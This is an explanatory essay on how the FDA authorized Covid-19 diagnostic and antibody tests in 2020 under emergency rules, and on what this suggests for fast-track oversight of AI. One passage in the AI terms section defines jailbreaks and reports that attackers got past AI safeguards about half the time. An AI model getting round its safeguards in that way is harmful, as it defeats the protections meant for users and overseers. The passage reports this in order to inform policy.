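# Emergency Authorization of Diagnostic Tests in 2020 and Its Lessons for Fast-Track Approval of AI Systems

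## What a diagnostic test measures and what an emergency authorization allows

An emergency authorization is temporary permission to use an unapproved product in a declared emergency, on a lower standard of evidence than the law normally requires. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, grants this permission as an Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) under section 564 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA has held this power since 2004 and used it on a smaller scale for H1N1 influenza and the Zika virus before Covid-19. It issued 17 EUAs for H1N1 tests in a year and 320 for Covid-19 tests in the first year of Covid-19, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department.

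Emergency authorization exists because, in a crisis, waiting for proof and acting without it are both dangerous. When Covid-19 reached the United States in January 2020, there was no test for it on the market, so doctors could not confirm who had the disease and health officials could not see where it was spreading. A poor test also does damage. A false negative can send an infectious person back to work, and a false positive on a test for past infection can convince someone who never had the disease that they have recovered from it. Berman and Zettler (2021), in *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations*, write that the lower legal standard gives the FDA flexibility but also allows products onto the market with less robust data on safety and effectiveness.

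Governments face a version of the same problem with artificial intelligence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. But a medical test needs a regulator's permission before it can be sold, so acting early means permitting it. Most AI systems need no permit, so acting early usually means restricting them.

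### What each kind of test detects

Covid-19 tests come in three main kinds. PCR and antigen tests detect the virus itself and are used to diagnose a current infection. Antibody tests detect the body's response to the virus and cannot be used to diagnose a current infection.

A polymerase chain reaction (PCR) test converts any viral genetic material in the sample from RNA into DNA, then copies the DNA repeatedly until there is enough to detect. Even a small amount of virus therefore gives a positive result, according to the FDA's *A Closer Look at COVID-19 Diagnostic Testing*. Most PCR tests need a laboratory, and results typically take one to three days. The test's sensitivity is also a weakness, because viral RNA can linger for up to 90 days after a positive test, according to the *Overview of Testing for SARS-CoV-2* from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal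 public health agency. A positive result is therefore strong evidence that viral material is present but weaker evidence that the person can still infect others. A negative result applies only to the time the sample was taken.

Antigen tests detect proteins from the virus, without the copying step. They take 15 to 30 minutes, cost less, and work in a clinic or at home. A positive result is usually right, but a negative one is less reliable because the test can miss small amounts of virus in the nose. The FDA therefore recommends repeating a negative test up to three times, 48 hours apart.

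The gap between what a test measures and what people want to know is widest for antibody tests. Antibodies usually become detectable one to three weeks after symptoms begin, so a test taken in the first days of illness will often come back negative. Some people never develop detectable antibodies. Others may test positive because they once caught one of the related coronaviruses that cause the common cold. Since vaccination began, a positive result for antibodies to the virus's spike protein can also come from the vaccine. In its *Interim Guidelines for COVID-19 Antibody Testing* (2020), the CDC warned against taking a positive result to mean immunity, because nobody yet knew what level of antibodies protected a person, or for how long. It also told employers not to use the results to decide who could return to the workplace. The tests could do a good job of estimating how much of a population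 had already had the virus.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Two numbers describe a test's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Developers measure both by running the test on samples whose true status they know.

Neither number answers the question that a person holding a positive result will ask, which is how likely the result is to be true. That figure is the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are true, and it depends on how common the condition is among the people tested:

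positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If 5% of 1,000 people have had an infection, 50 should test positive for antibodies and 950 should test negative. A test with 90% sensitivity correctly identifies 45 of the 50 and misses five. If its specificity is 95%, it also gives false positives for an average of 47.5 of the 950. Only 45 of the 92.5 positive results are therefore true, a positive predictive value of 49%, which means that more than half of the people who test positive never had the virus.

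If the specificity rises to 99.8% and nothing else changes, the false positives fall from 47.5 to 1.9 and the predictive value rises to 96%. The two tests would look much alike on a label, but the less specific one produces 25 times as many false positives in use.

The CDC guidelines work the sum for several populations, always with 90% sensitivity:

| Share of people who truly have antibodies | One test, 95% specificity | One test, 99.8% specificity | Two different tests in sequence, each 95% |
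|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26.9% | 90.2% | 86.9% |
| 5% | 48.6% | 95.9% | 94.5% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| 30% | 88.5% | 99.5% | 99.3% |

The last column shows the CDC's remedy for a mediocre test, which is to give everyone who tests positive a second test of a different design and count only those who are positive on both. This works well, but it misses more people who have antibodies, which the table does not show. If the two tests err independently, 81% of people with antibodies will test positive on both, so in the example above the pair misses nine or ten of the 50, while a single test misses five. The other remedy is to test people who are likely to have had the disease. The CDC calculated that the same 95%-specific test reaches a predictive value above 95% once more than 52% of those tested have antibodies.

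The amount of evidence behind a test matters as much as the accuracy figure its maker reports, because a small study saves time but may not distinguish a good test from a poor one. At 5% prevalence, a test with a specificity of only 95% will be wrong about half the time when it gives a positive result. Yet that test has about a one in five chance of getting a perfect score on 30 samples from people who never had the virus (0.95 multiplied by itself 30 times is 0.21). The maker needs 59 correct results in a row before that chance drops below 5%. Ruling out a specificity under 99.5%, the level the CDC wanted for populations where few people had been exposed, takes about 600 by the same standard.

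### The normal standard and the emergency one

In ordinary times, a new medical device reaches the US market by one of two main routes. Premarket approval, the stricter route, requires the maker to submit evidence that gives "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. The other, known as 510(k) after its section of the law, requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. In *A Test of the Emergency (Use Authorization) System*, Gibbs and Javitt (2021), two lawyers who represented test makers and laboratories during the pandemic, stress that equivalence is a shorter way of establishing the same safety and effectiveness, though it can look like a lower standard.

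For an EUA, the FDA needs only to find it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. It bases this judgment on the totality of the scientific evidence, which by statute includes well-controlled clinical trials only "if available". FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) stated that, for diagnostics, the agency might accept safety data from bench testing alone if clinical data did not exist. As evidence of performance, the agency would consider results on contrived samples, which laboratories make by adding viral material when patient samples are scarce.

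The FDA still set numerical targets. For laboratory-based molecular tests, which include PCR tests, it recommended a sensitivity of at least 95% and a specificity of at least 98%, according to *FDA Took Steps to Help Make Tests Available* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. So for these tests, the emergency standard mostly changed how strong a maker's evidence for its figures had to be.

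FDA officials told the GAO that a full approval application for a test runs to about 2,000 pages, while a commercial manufacturer's EUA submission runs to between 100 and 200. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing*, an extract from an article by the FDA officials Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, reports that developing, validating and deploying a test takes weeks under an EUA and several months to more than a year by the traditional route.

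### How an EUA begins

Before the FDA can authorize a test for emergency use, a cabinet secretary must formally find a danger. The health secretary can find a public health emergency, the defense secretary a military one and the homeland security secretary a domestic one, or the government can identify a "material threat" under a separate statute. A significant potential for an emergency is enough. The health secretary must then declare that circumstances justify emergency use of a type of product. For Covid-19 tests, the declaration came on February 4, 2020, four days after the separate, better-known declaration of a public health emergency. The two-step procedure is still in regular use. HHS's *Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2026) rests on a finding of actual or potential military emergency that the Secretary of War made on July 15, 2026.

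Once a declaration is in force, the FDA may authorize any number of products under it, provided that each meets four criteria. The full wording is in the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*, and in substance they are:

1. The agent that the declaration names, here the virus, can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
2. It is reasonable to believe, on the totality of the evidence, that the product may be effective in diagnosing, treating or preventing that disease.
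3. The product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
4. No adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

A shortage can satisfy the fourth criterion even when an approved product is on sale, because under the FDA's 2017 guidance a product counts as unavailable if supplies cannot fully meet the need. This criterion is also the most likely to stop being met, since each full approval weakens the case for emergency products of the same kind.

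Every EUA carries conditions. As far as the emergency allows, the FDA must ensure that health workers and patients know that the product has only emergency status, what its significant known risks and benefits are, and how much remains unknown. Patients must also be told that they may refuse it. The FDA must require monitoring and reporting of adverse events, and makers must keep records and open them to inspection. The FDA may also choose to restrict who distributes and administers the product, control its advertising, and order the maker to keep collecting data on how well it works. For Covid-19 tests, the FDA required developers to gather performance data and report suspected false results, and it required laboratories to use each test as its label directed. A developer needed the FDA's permission to change its test.

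An EUA gave developers legal protection against many claims for loss, under a 2005 law on emergency countermeasures, and made insurance payment easier to obtain. Companies therefore had a reason to seek review even when the rules allowed them to sell tests without it.

### How an EUA ends

An EUA can end by revocation or expiry. The FDA can revoke it if the criteria no longer hold or if public health requires it. When the health secretary ends the underlying declaration, every EUA issued under it expires, even if the FDA has found no fault with the products.

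Unapproved products can remain in stock after an authorization ends, so Congress required enough notice before a declaration ends for makers to dispose of that stock or take it back. A patient already receiving an unapproved product may continue if the attending physician finds it necessary. To keep emergency status from becoming permanent, Congress also required the FDA to review each authorization periodically. If an authorization lasts more than a year, the agency must explain to the sponsor in writing what stands in the way of full approval and what each side should do about it. The statute leaves all of these decisions to the agency's discretion, which gives the courts little room to second-guess them.

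On June 29, 2026, the health secretary determined that the circumstances justifying emergency use of Covid-19 tests no longer existed. The declaration ends 180 days later, on December 26, 2026, according to the summary of the official notice in the Rural Health Information Hub's *Public Inspection* (2026). *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Big Molecule Watch, explains that makers still selling tests under an EUA must go through the standard routes. Drugs and biological products have until June 29, 2027. In its 2017 guidance, the FDA insisted that an EUA was not a long-term alternative to approval, but the declaration for Covid-19 tests will have lasted almost seven years.

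### Lowering the evidence, postponing review, waiving review

In 2020 the FDA relaxed its rules in three separate ways, which carry different risks.

A regulator that lowers the evidence standard still examines a product before anyone uses it but accepts weaker proof, as when it grants an EUA based on contrived samples. The inspector general's office notes that these samples are less reliable than samples from patients. The laboratory chooses how much virus to add to a contrived sample, while the amount in real infections varies. The regulator may authorize a test that turns out to be poor, but it has a record of the evidence it accepted, and the EUA's conditions bind the developer from the first day.

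Under the FDA's 2020 policies for PCR and other diagnostic tests, a qualifying developer could put its test into use before the agency reviewed it. The developer checked its own test, notified the FDA, began testing or selling, and had 15 business days to file an EUA request. The FDA allowed this through enforcement discretion, a regulator's decision not to act against products that lack the required permission. It also published a notification list of tests whose developers had contacted it and to which it did not object. The FDA had not reviewed these tests, though a reader could easily mistake the list for an endorsement.

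When a regulator waives review, it does not expect an application. The FDA waived review of antibody tests from March 16 to May 4, 2020, provided that developers validated their tests, notified the agency and supplied certain information with the results.

The first approach differs from the other two mainly in what the regulator learns after a product enters use. Developers on the notification lists had no EUA and therefore no EUA conditions to meet, and the inspector general's office points out that this freed them from the duty to report performance problems. As a result, the FDA had the least information about the tests it had examined least. It could still receive complaints and look for problems itself, but developers began routinely reporting data only once their tests were authorized.

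Postponing a review can also come close to waiving it, because if applications arrive faster than reviewers can read them, the review may not happen while the product still matters. The GAO found that 370 tests were still in use under enforcement discretion at the end of September 2021, although the FDA had not yet reviewed their requests. It criticized the FDA for having no policy on when such discretion should begin and end. The FDA has since issued guidance on the factors it plans to consider before adopting an enforcement policy for tests in a future emergency.

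### Terms for AI systems

General-purpose AI systems, which Bengio and colleagues define as models and systems able to perform a wide variety of tasks, are the ones that raise comparable questions. A frontier model matches or exceeds the most capable models available at the time. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and the provider can switch off access. The provider of an open-weight model publishes its numerical parameters, called weights, so anyone can keep and run a copy that the provider cannot take back. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help or acting dangerously, such as training it to refuse certain requests or monitoring its use after release. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block.

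AI safeguards have improved, but they are not reliable. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards around half the time when given ten attempts. It also reported that the leading open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary of the 2026 edition, notes that misuse of open-weight models is particularly hard to prevent and trace.

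## PCR tests: one authorized test, then many on weaker evidence

For most of February 2020, the United States had one authorized test for Covid-19, and most of the laboratories meant to run it could not. The FDA then let laboratories use their own tests before it had reviewed them, and many of those tests had problems. Some critics conclude that the FDA was too strict in February, and others that it was too lax from March on.

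### The CDC test fails

The CDC is usually the first US body to get samples of a new pathogen, so it usually develops the first test. It began work soon after the virus's genome was published on January 12, 2020. The work went to a research laboratory with two or three scientists, an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000 and no procedures for making test kits. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), the lead scientist told managers on January 15 that the work needed about 20 more people. About 13 came, some part-time.

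The laboratory also needed synthetic viral material to check the test. Outside suppliers could not start for at least two weeks, so the laboratory pressed the CDC facility already making the test's reagents to make this material too. The facility normally kept the two jobs apart, because a trace of viral material in the reagents can make a test react when no virus is present, but it agreed and took extra precautions. The CDC then shipped kits before it had finished checking their quality.

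The FDA authorized the test on February 4, a day after receiving the CDC's complete submission. Within two days, the CDC began sending it to 115 public health and military laboratories. Each public health laboratory had to verify that the kit performed as described before using it on patients.

The kit tested for three stretches of viral genetic material, called N1, N2 and N3. For each stretch it contained primers, short pieces of DNA that mark out what the reaction should copy, and a probe that gives off light as the copying proceeds. Wells that hold only water should stay dark, but in many laboratories those for N3 lit up. On February 10 the CDC told the FDA that ten public health laboratories had reported the problem, and two days later the number was 26. N1 also failed in six laboratories, according to a later CDC count.

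Laboratories could not use the kit without verifying it, which kept a faulty kit away from patients. But they had no other test to use.

The FDA and the CDC have given different accounts of the cause. On February 21 the FDA learned that the CDC had still not confirmed what was wrong and sent an official to the CDC's laboratories. The official concluded that the design was sound and that contamination during manufacturing had caused the problem. The cause mattered because the CDC would have needed authorization for a new test if the design was at fault.

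CDC scientists later reached a more mixed conclusion. Lee, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus ... diagnostic panel*, ran wells with no viral material in them, using reagents from three sources. The share that lit up was as follows:

| Source of the reagents | N1 | N3 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch the CDC had used to validate the test | 0% | 0.5–2% |
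| Kit from the lot sent to laboratories | 2% | 97% |
| Commercial supplier | not tested | 0.5–2% |

The N1 problem was contamination. Sequencing of the reaction products found copies of a synthetic template that the CDC had made at about the same time as the kits, identifiable by four altered letters in its sequence. Sequencing found no contaminant for N3. Its probe was pairing with one of the primers, and the reaction copied the paired strands and gave off light. Lee and colleagues call this a design flaw because it happened with reagents from every source.

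The sequencing is stronger evidence than a site visit because it shows which molecules produced the signal. It does not explain why one design failed in 97% of wells with the distributed kit and in 2% or fewer with the others. The team found that older reagents failed more often but could not say what else affected the rate. The low rates suggest how a design flaw could get through validation. If one blank well in 100 gives a false signal, a run of 30 blank wells will show none about three times in four.

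### Why no other test could take its place

Many hospital and university laboratories design their own tests and use them in-house. The FDA regards these laboratory-developed tests as medical devices, but it had generally chosen not to enforce its device requirements for them. But in declared emergencies it was stricter. It expected laboratories to get an EUA for their own Covid-19 tests, as it had in six earlier emergencies, because it feared that poor tests would undermine the public health response.

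To get an EUA, developers had to validate their tests with samples or an acceptable substitute. In February the United States had few known patients, and at first only certain developers, such as those qualified to handle live virus, could get viral material. Most could not get samples or a substitute until mid-to-late March. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022) reports a survey of 237 developers, in which 173 of the 226 who had tried to get validation material found this challenging or somewhat challenging.

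Some obstacles were administrative. The FDA's application template was 30 pages long before the agency cut it to nine, and until February the agency accepted applications only on paper. Many laboratories did not know they could apply.

The FDA was also slow to realize how little testing was going on. It dealt with the CDC as the test's developer and had no regular contact with the laboratories using the test. It knew by February 12 that 26 laboratories had trouble with the test, but it assumed that dozens of others were testing until it learned otherwise from press reports. When it asked the CDC on February 21, the CDC said that seven public health laboratories were using the test and that those seven and its own laboratories in Atlanta were meeting the nation's needs.

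Three days later the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked the FDA to let some of its members use their own tests at once. Gibbs and Javitt write that the FDA at first turned down such offers. On February 26 the agency let laboratories run the CDC test without N3, after the CDC supplied data showing that leaving it out would not harm the results. The CDC began sending out new kits on February 28.

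The FDA and the CDC also brought in outside manufacturers. After the FDA added two contractors to the CDC's authorization, suppliers released more than a million tests in the first week of March, more than five million in the second and more than ten million in the third.

### The policy of February 29

On February 29 the FDA authorized a second test, from the New York State Department of Health. New York had used a shortcut proposed by the FDA that let developers rely on the CDC's design and data and show that their own tests performed comparably. The FDA opened the shortcut to all developers in March.

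On the same day, the FDA announced that laboratories certified under federal law for high-complexity testing could start testing patients with tests they had developed for their own use, without waiting for an EUA. A laboratory could begin once it had validated its test and notified the FDA, and had 15 business days to file its EUA request.

The FDA checked incoming requests for obvious problems. Its officials told the GAO that this cursory check did not ensure that a test was accurate, and that they found some faults only in a full review.

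The FDA also asked for weaker evidence. It recommended testing fewer patient samples, a number it judged just enough to show acceptable performance, and more contrived samples, which developers could make with inactivated virus or viral RNA. The FDA authorized 59 tests based on contrived samples.

In May, when patient samples were easier to get, the FDA began recommending them instead of contrived samples. By the end of that month it had revised one of its templates six times. A developer who had applied with contrived samples could find out during review that they no longer sufficed, and would have to repeat the experiments. Of the developers surveyed, 65% said adapting to the changing requirements was challenging or somewhat challenging. The FDA later sent standard panels of viral material to makers of molecular tests so that users could compare the tests.

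The response to the new policy was fast:

| Date in 2020 | Laboratories that had notified the FDA | Tests with an EUA |
|---|---|---|
| February 29 | – | 2 |
| First week of March | 7 | – |
| End of March | 65 | 23 |
| May 11 | 245 | – |
| End of May | – | 117 |

The FDA extended the policy to commercial manufacturers on March 16, but few used it. Most preferred to get an EUA before selling their tests. One developer that went ahead without one found that insurers would not pay for its test.

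On March 16 the FDA also announced that states could authorize laboratories within their borders without an application to the agency. Eight states and Puerto Rico took up the offer. When the GAO checked in April 2021, six states had authorized 91 laboratories, which had developed 121 molecular tests. All six had used the FDA's guidance in setting up their reviews. Because these laboratories did not submit requests to the FDA, the agency's findings on laboratory tests provide little evidence about theirs.

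### What the reviews found

Seven laboratories told the FDA in the first week that they were starting to test. One later withdrew its test because of contamination, and three others had design or validation problems. The FDA then analyzed the first 125 EUA requests from laboratories and found such problems in 82 (66%). It worked with the laboratories to fix the problems and eventually denied authorization to several tests. It found similar problems in commercial tests.

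The 82 tests with design or validation problems did not necessarily all give patients wrong answers. A design problem can make a test inaccurate, but a validation problem means that the laboratory had not shown its test to be accurate, and the test might still have worked well. FDA officials told the GAO that only a full review might reveal, for example, that a developer had used contrived samples instead of live virus. But the FDA itself had recommended more contrived samples in February, so some developers may have fallen short of a standard that rose while they waited.

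There is also no good comparison group. One lead reviewer estimated that 80% of all EUA submissions needed revisions, whether or not the test was already in use. Needing revisions is a looser criterion than having a design or validation problem, but the estimate still suggests that poor applications were the norm and that the early laboratories may have been no worse than other applicants.

Inexperience was probably a large part of the reason. Only 28% of the developers surveyed had taken a product through FDA approval or clearance. Among those that had been through both an EUA and an ordinary device review, 20 of 22 received an EUA for their first Covid-19 test, compared with 64 of 159 that had been through neither. These figures cover only the developers who answered, and the more experienced firms may also have had better tests. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of COVID-19 Tests* reports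 that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, which assessed the FDA's response at the agency's request, also found that test developers had a limited understanding of how to validate a diagnostic test.

### The review queue

The FDA's microbiology staff normally process around 100 diagnostic test applications a year. In the spring of 2020, they received more than 100 EUA requests a month for three months, on top of their ordinary work. The FDA had no national testing strategy for setting priorities among tests, so it reviewed everything. Reviewers emailed developers back and forth until they could decide, and one described having 28 submissions at once, more than double any previous load.

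The average time to review and decide on a request rose from three days in March 2020 to 65 days in December 2021. By then the FDA had received nearly 3,400 requests. It had tripled the staff working on them, from 60 in March 2020 to 180 a year later, and at one point the division had only two people left to work on anything other than Covid-19. Reviews of other diagnostic devices slowed as a result. The averages are approximate, because Booz Allen Hamilton found that the FDA's computer system made it difficult to track review times precisely.

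In May 2020, the FDA began giving priority to tests that would widen access, such as home tests, to those that could process thousands of samples a day, and to tests already in use without review. It also began turning away low-volume tests and incomplete applications. Many developers found the change confusing, and the FDA did not finalize the policy until October. By then, some developers had been waiting five months or more for a refusal. From November, reviewers gave developers only 24 to 48 hours to respond to comments.

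The queue made the February 29 policy riskier over time. A laboratory had to file within 15 business days, but the policy set no deadline for the FDA to answer. The GAO found that 65% of the commercial diagnostic tests still on a notification list in November 2021 had been there for at least a year.

### Too strict in February, too lax afterwards

The case that the FDA was too strict rests on the 25 days between the first authorization and the second. For most of that time, the agency relied on a test that only a handful of laboratories could run, and it required other laboratories to get permission they would not normally have needed. Laboratories came forward quickly in March, which suggests that some had been nearly ready. Two stakeholders interviewed by the GAO said the EUA process might have stymied the early response.

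The FDA has a reasonable answer. It told the GAO that no developer except the CDC had sent it a set of clinical validation data until the end of February. If laboratories lacked samples for validation, dropping the EUA requirement would not have supplied them. But the lack of submissions is weak evidence that nobody was ready, because many laboratories did not know they could apply, and others may have thought it not worth the effort. The February 29 policy also both let laboratories start early and asked for less evidence, so the rush of notifications cannot show which change mattered more.

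Strictness probably delayed some laboratories by up to three and a half weeks, a long time when an epidemic is growing. But only seven laboratories notified the FDA in the first week, which does not suggest that hundreds of working tests had been sitting idle.

Judging by the first seven, earlier permission would also have let in faulty tests. This does not show that prior review was safer, because the CDC test had been through prior review and still failed. The FDA assessed a design and the data submitted with it, but could not assess a contaminated batch that reached laboratories afterwards. A second authorized test and a way to find out quickly that the first had failed might have helped most in February.

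The criticism that the FDA was too lax is weaker for March than for later months. If the FDA had insisted on reviewing every laboratory's test before use, it would have faced an even longer queue and held back good tests along with bad ones. Of the 125 requests it analyzed, 43 had no design or validation problem. The policy also applied only to laboratories certified for complex testing.

By the fall of 2020 that defense was weaker. The FDA had granted nearly 300 EUAs, and its officials told the GAO that by then they believed the risks of unauthorized tests had begun to outweigh the benefits. The agency nevertheless kept the policy until November 2021. It had not said in advance what would end the policy, so it never reached a point at which it had to stop.

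Neither side can show how much harm resulted. Some infectious people may have gone home without precautions after a false negative, and others may have gone undiagnosed because tests were scarce, but nobody counted either group. The FDA does not track how many tests developers distribute or laboratories use. When the GAO looked at the websites of 25 commercial diagnostic tests on a notification list, at least five appeared to be on sale. The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that the number of poor tests used and their effect on public health remained unknown.

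Several proposals would ease the tradeoff between speed and review. FDA officials have argued for authorizing a small number of well-validated tests and using contract manufacturers from the outset, and the growth in supply of the CDC's test in March 2020 partly supports this. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that the FDA look into certifying laboratories before an emergency, so that they could use their own validated tests without an EUA. It also suggested a federal program to validate all tests during an emergency, so that each developer would not have to find samples. The FDA agreed to both recommendations. The value of certification would depend on how well it identified laboratories that could validate a test, since the laboratories covered by the February 29 policy were already certified for complex work.

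### Who regulates a laboratory's own tests

On August 19, 2020, HHS announced that the FDA would no longer require review of laboratory-developed tests, including Covid-19 tests, before use unless the agency first went through formal rulemaking with public comment. Laboratories could still apply for an EUA voluntarily, and some wanted one for the insurance coverage and legal protection that came with it. In October, the FDA said it would decline to review these requests so its staff could focus on tests with greater public health benefit. By the end of September 2021, it had declined 230 of them. Two laboratory associations told the GAO that the decision had created uncertainty and confusion.

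HHS withdrew the policy on November 15, 2021. The same day, the FDA said it expected Covid-19 tests, including laboratory-developed ones, to have an EUA before use. Of the 370 unreviewed tests the GAO counted that autumn, 285 were laboratory-developed.

The FDA then tried to settle the question for all such tests. A final rule of May 6, 2024 added the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to its definition of in vitro diagnostic products, the category that covers tests on human samples. The rule would have brought laboratories under the same framework as makers of medical devices. Laboratory groups sued, and on March 31, 2025 a federal district court in Texas struck the rule down. AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) reports that the court found the FDA had exceeded its authority. AABB, an association for blood banking and transfusion medicine,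 had opposed the rule, arguing that it could burden laboratories financially, stifle innovation and compromise patient care.

The FDA did not appeal, and on September 19, 2025, it removed the ten words from its regulations (FDA, 2025). MedTech Dive described the removal as the formal end of a decades-long effort to expand oversight of the laboratory industry. According to the trade magazine CLP, the change returned laboratory-developed tests to the FDA's earlier policy of enforcement discretion.

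Four days later the FDA responded to the GAO's criticism by publishing *Consideration of Enforcement Policies for In Vitro Diagnostic Tests* (2025). Before starting or ending enforcement discretion in an emergency, the agency plans to weigh the need for tests, the benefits and risks of using unreviewed ones, the availability of authorized alternatives, and factors that could limit harm from false results, such as the maker's experience and public disclosure that the FDA has not reviewed the test. The FDA expects to end such a policy when, for example, authorized tests can meet the need. It has not set a numerical threshold for that, and it may lengthen or shorten the period as an emergency develops.

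The guidance assumes that the FDA can choose whether to enforce its requirements. The Texas ruling puts that in doubt for laboratory-developed tests. The case concerned a general rule and did not decide what the FDA may do in a declared emergency. But a laboratory told to wait for an EUA, as laboratories were in February 2020, would now have a stronger argument for refusing.

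## Antibody tests: sold without prior review

From March 16 to May 4, 2020, the FDA let companies sell antibody tests, also called serology tests, without ever applying for an EUA. Developers of PCR tests could also start before review, but the FDA expected an application from them within 15 business days. By the end of April, 164 manufacturers had told the FDA they were entering the antibody market. Some of their tests performed poorly, and companies marketed many of them in ways that broke the FDA's conditions. Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, who oversaw devices and diagnostic tests at the FDA, called the policy "flawed" in *The FDA's Experience with Covid-19 Antibody Tests* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2021).

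### Why the FDA was more lenient

The FDA's *Policy for Diagnostic Tests for Coronavirus Disease-2019 during the Public Health Emergency* (2020) allowed antibody tests to be sold without prior review because they are less complex than molecular tests and serve only to identify antibodies. They were not meant to diagnose infection, so a wrong result seemed less dangerous than a wrong PCR result.

The FDA was also short of reviewers. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the FDA chose to concentrate them on diagnostic tests, and antibody tests had played only a limited part in earlier emergencies.

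Officials later put more weight on research. In *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, a defense published on the day the policy ended, Shah and Shuren wrote that early tests could help show how many people in a community had been infected, whether antibodies gave immunity and for how long. Reports of infections without symptoms had made the first question more pressing. But the FDA did not mention research when it gave its reason in March, and in April it described the purpose as early patient access, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA updates on COVID-19 and serological tests* (2020). The FDA may well have had research in mind from the start, but it did not restrict the tests to studies.

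Research also needs tests with known error rates. A survey can use a mediocre test, because researchers who know its sensitivity and specificity can correct for its mistakes:

share truly infected = (share testing positive + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that 5% of a population has antibodies and the test has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. About 9.25% of people will test positive, and the formula gives the correct share, 5%. If the maker claims a specificity of 99% and researchers use that figure, the formula gives 9.3%, nearly twice the true share. Under the March policy, only the maker had to check the claim.

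### The conditions of sale

A seller had to validate its test, notify the FDA and put warnings in the test reports. The FDA suggested four warnings:

- The FDA has not reviewed the test.
- A negative result does not rule out infection.
- Nobody should use the result as the sole basis for diagnosing or excluding an infection.
- A positive result may come from a different coronavirus.

The warnings did not include the test's accuracy or the possibility that someone with antibodies could catch the virus again.

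The FDA recommended that makers check whether antibodies to other viruses set off the test, whether it could tell different classes of antibody apart, and how well it performed on samples from patients with confirmed Covid-19. It did not suggest how many samples to use or what score to reach. The conditions were looser than those for PCR kits, and the FDA tightened them on May 4:

| | PCR kit, March 16 | Antibody kit, March 16 | Antibody kit, May 4 |
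|---|---|---|---|
| Validation before sale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the FDA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Performance data | On the maker's website | No requirement | Summary sent to the FDA |
| EUA request | Within 15 business days | None | Within 10 business days |
| Numerical target | Yes | None | Yes |
| If the FDA found a serious problem | Suspend distribution and recall | Not stated | Suspend distribution |

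FDA officials later pointed to a further safeguard. Only laboratories certified for high-complexity testing could use the unreviewed tests, and their staff would have the expertise to tell a good test from a bad one. This limit came from the federal law on laboratory certification, which treats every new test as high-complexity until the FDA authorizes it for other settings. But in March the FDA wrote only that the antibody policy covered testing in laboratories or by health workers at the point of care, and that it excluded home testing. It did not state the certification rule in the antibody section until May. A doctor's office relying on the March text could easily have concluded that it was allowed to use the tests.

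### What reached the market

Within two weeks, 37 commercial manufacturers had notified the FDA, and by the end of April 164 had, according to Fierce Biotech. These notifications are only a rough measure of the market, because some of the manufacturers may have sold few tests and other companies may have sold tests without notifying the agency.

Shuren and Stenzel noted that makers of diagnostic tests had generally sold their own products, and few had used the notification route. Some antibody sellers, by contrast, were marketing tests made by other companies, typically outside the United States. False claims and falsified data were also much more common among antibody tests. The March policy relied on the seller's own validation, which is a weak safeguard when the seller did not make the product and even weaker when the data are falsified.

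*Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021), a case study from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, describes a market in which established diagnostics firms competed with companies that also sold scar lotion or "male enhancement powder". A company called Bodysphere announced that its test had an EUA. The FDA denied this on March 31, but by then news reports had presented the test as a breakthrough. Other companies claimed FDA approval for tests that the agency had never reviewed. Shah and Shuren also reported false claims that tests could diagnose Covid-19 and that people could use them at home.

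The FDA's website may have made such claims easier to believe. It listed the tests the agency had been notified of, and West and colleagues argue that the listing gave poor products a "veneer" of FDA acceptability.

The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on antibody tests, mistakenly believing they would help diagnose active infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97%, but West and colleagues put the actual figure close to 20%. At that specificity, about four in five people without antibodies would test positive.

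### Tests as proof of immunity

The FDA had planned for the danger that people would use antibody tests to diagnose infections, but much of the public demand came from people who wanted to know whether they were immune. On March 31, 113 members of Congress from both parties urged the health secretary to deploy antibody tests rapidly, saying citizens could use them for "proving their immunity". West and colleagues found that officials mentioned antibody testing 45 times in White House briefings on the pandemic, and that the briefings did not always reflect how little anyone knew about immunity. Germany, Chile, the United Kingdom and the United States all considered "immunity passports", which would exempt people with antibodies from restrictions. Scientists objected that the passports would give people a reason to get infected. By the end of April, the World Health Organization had warned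 against the idea.

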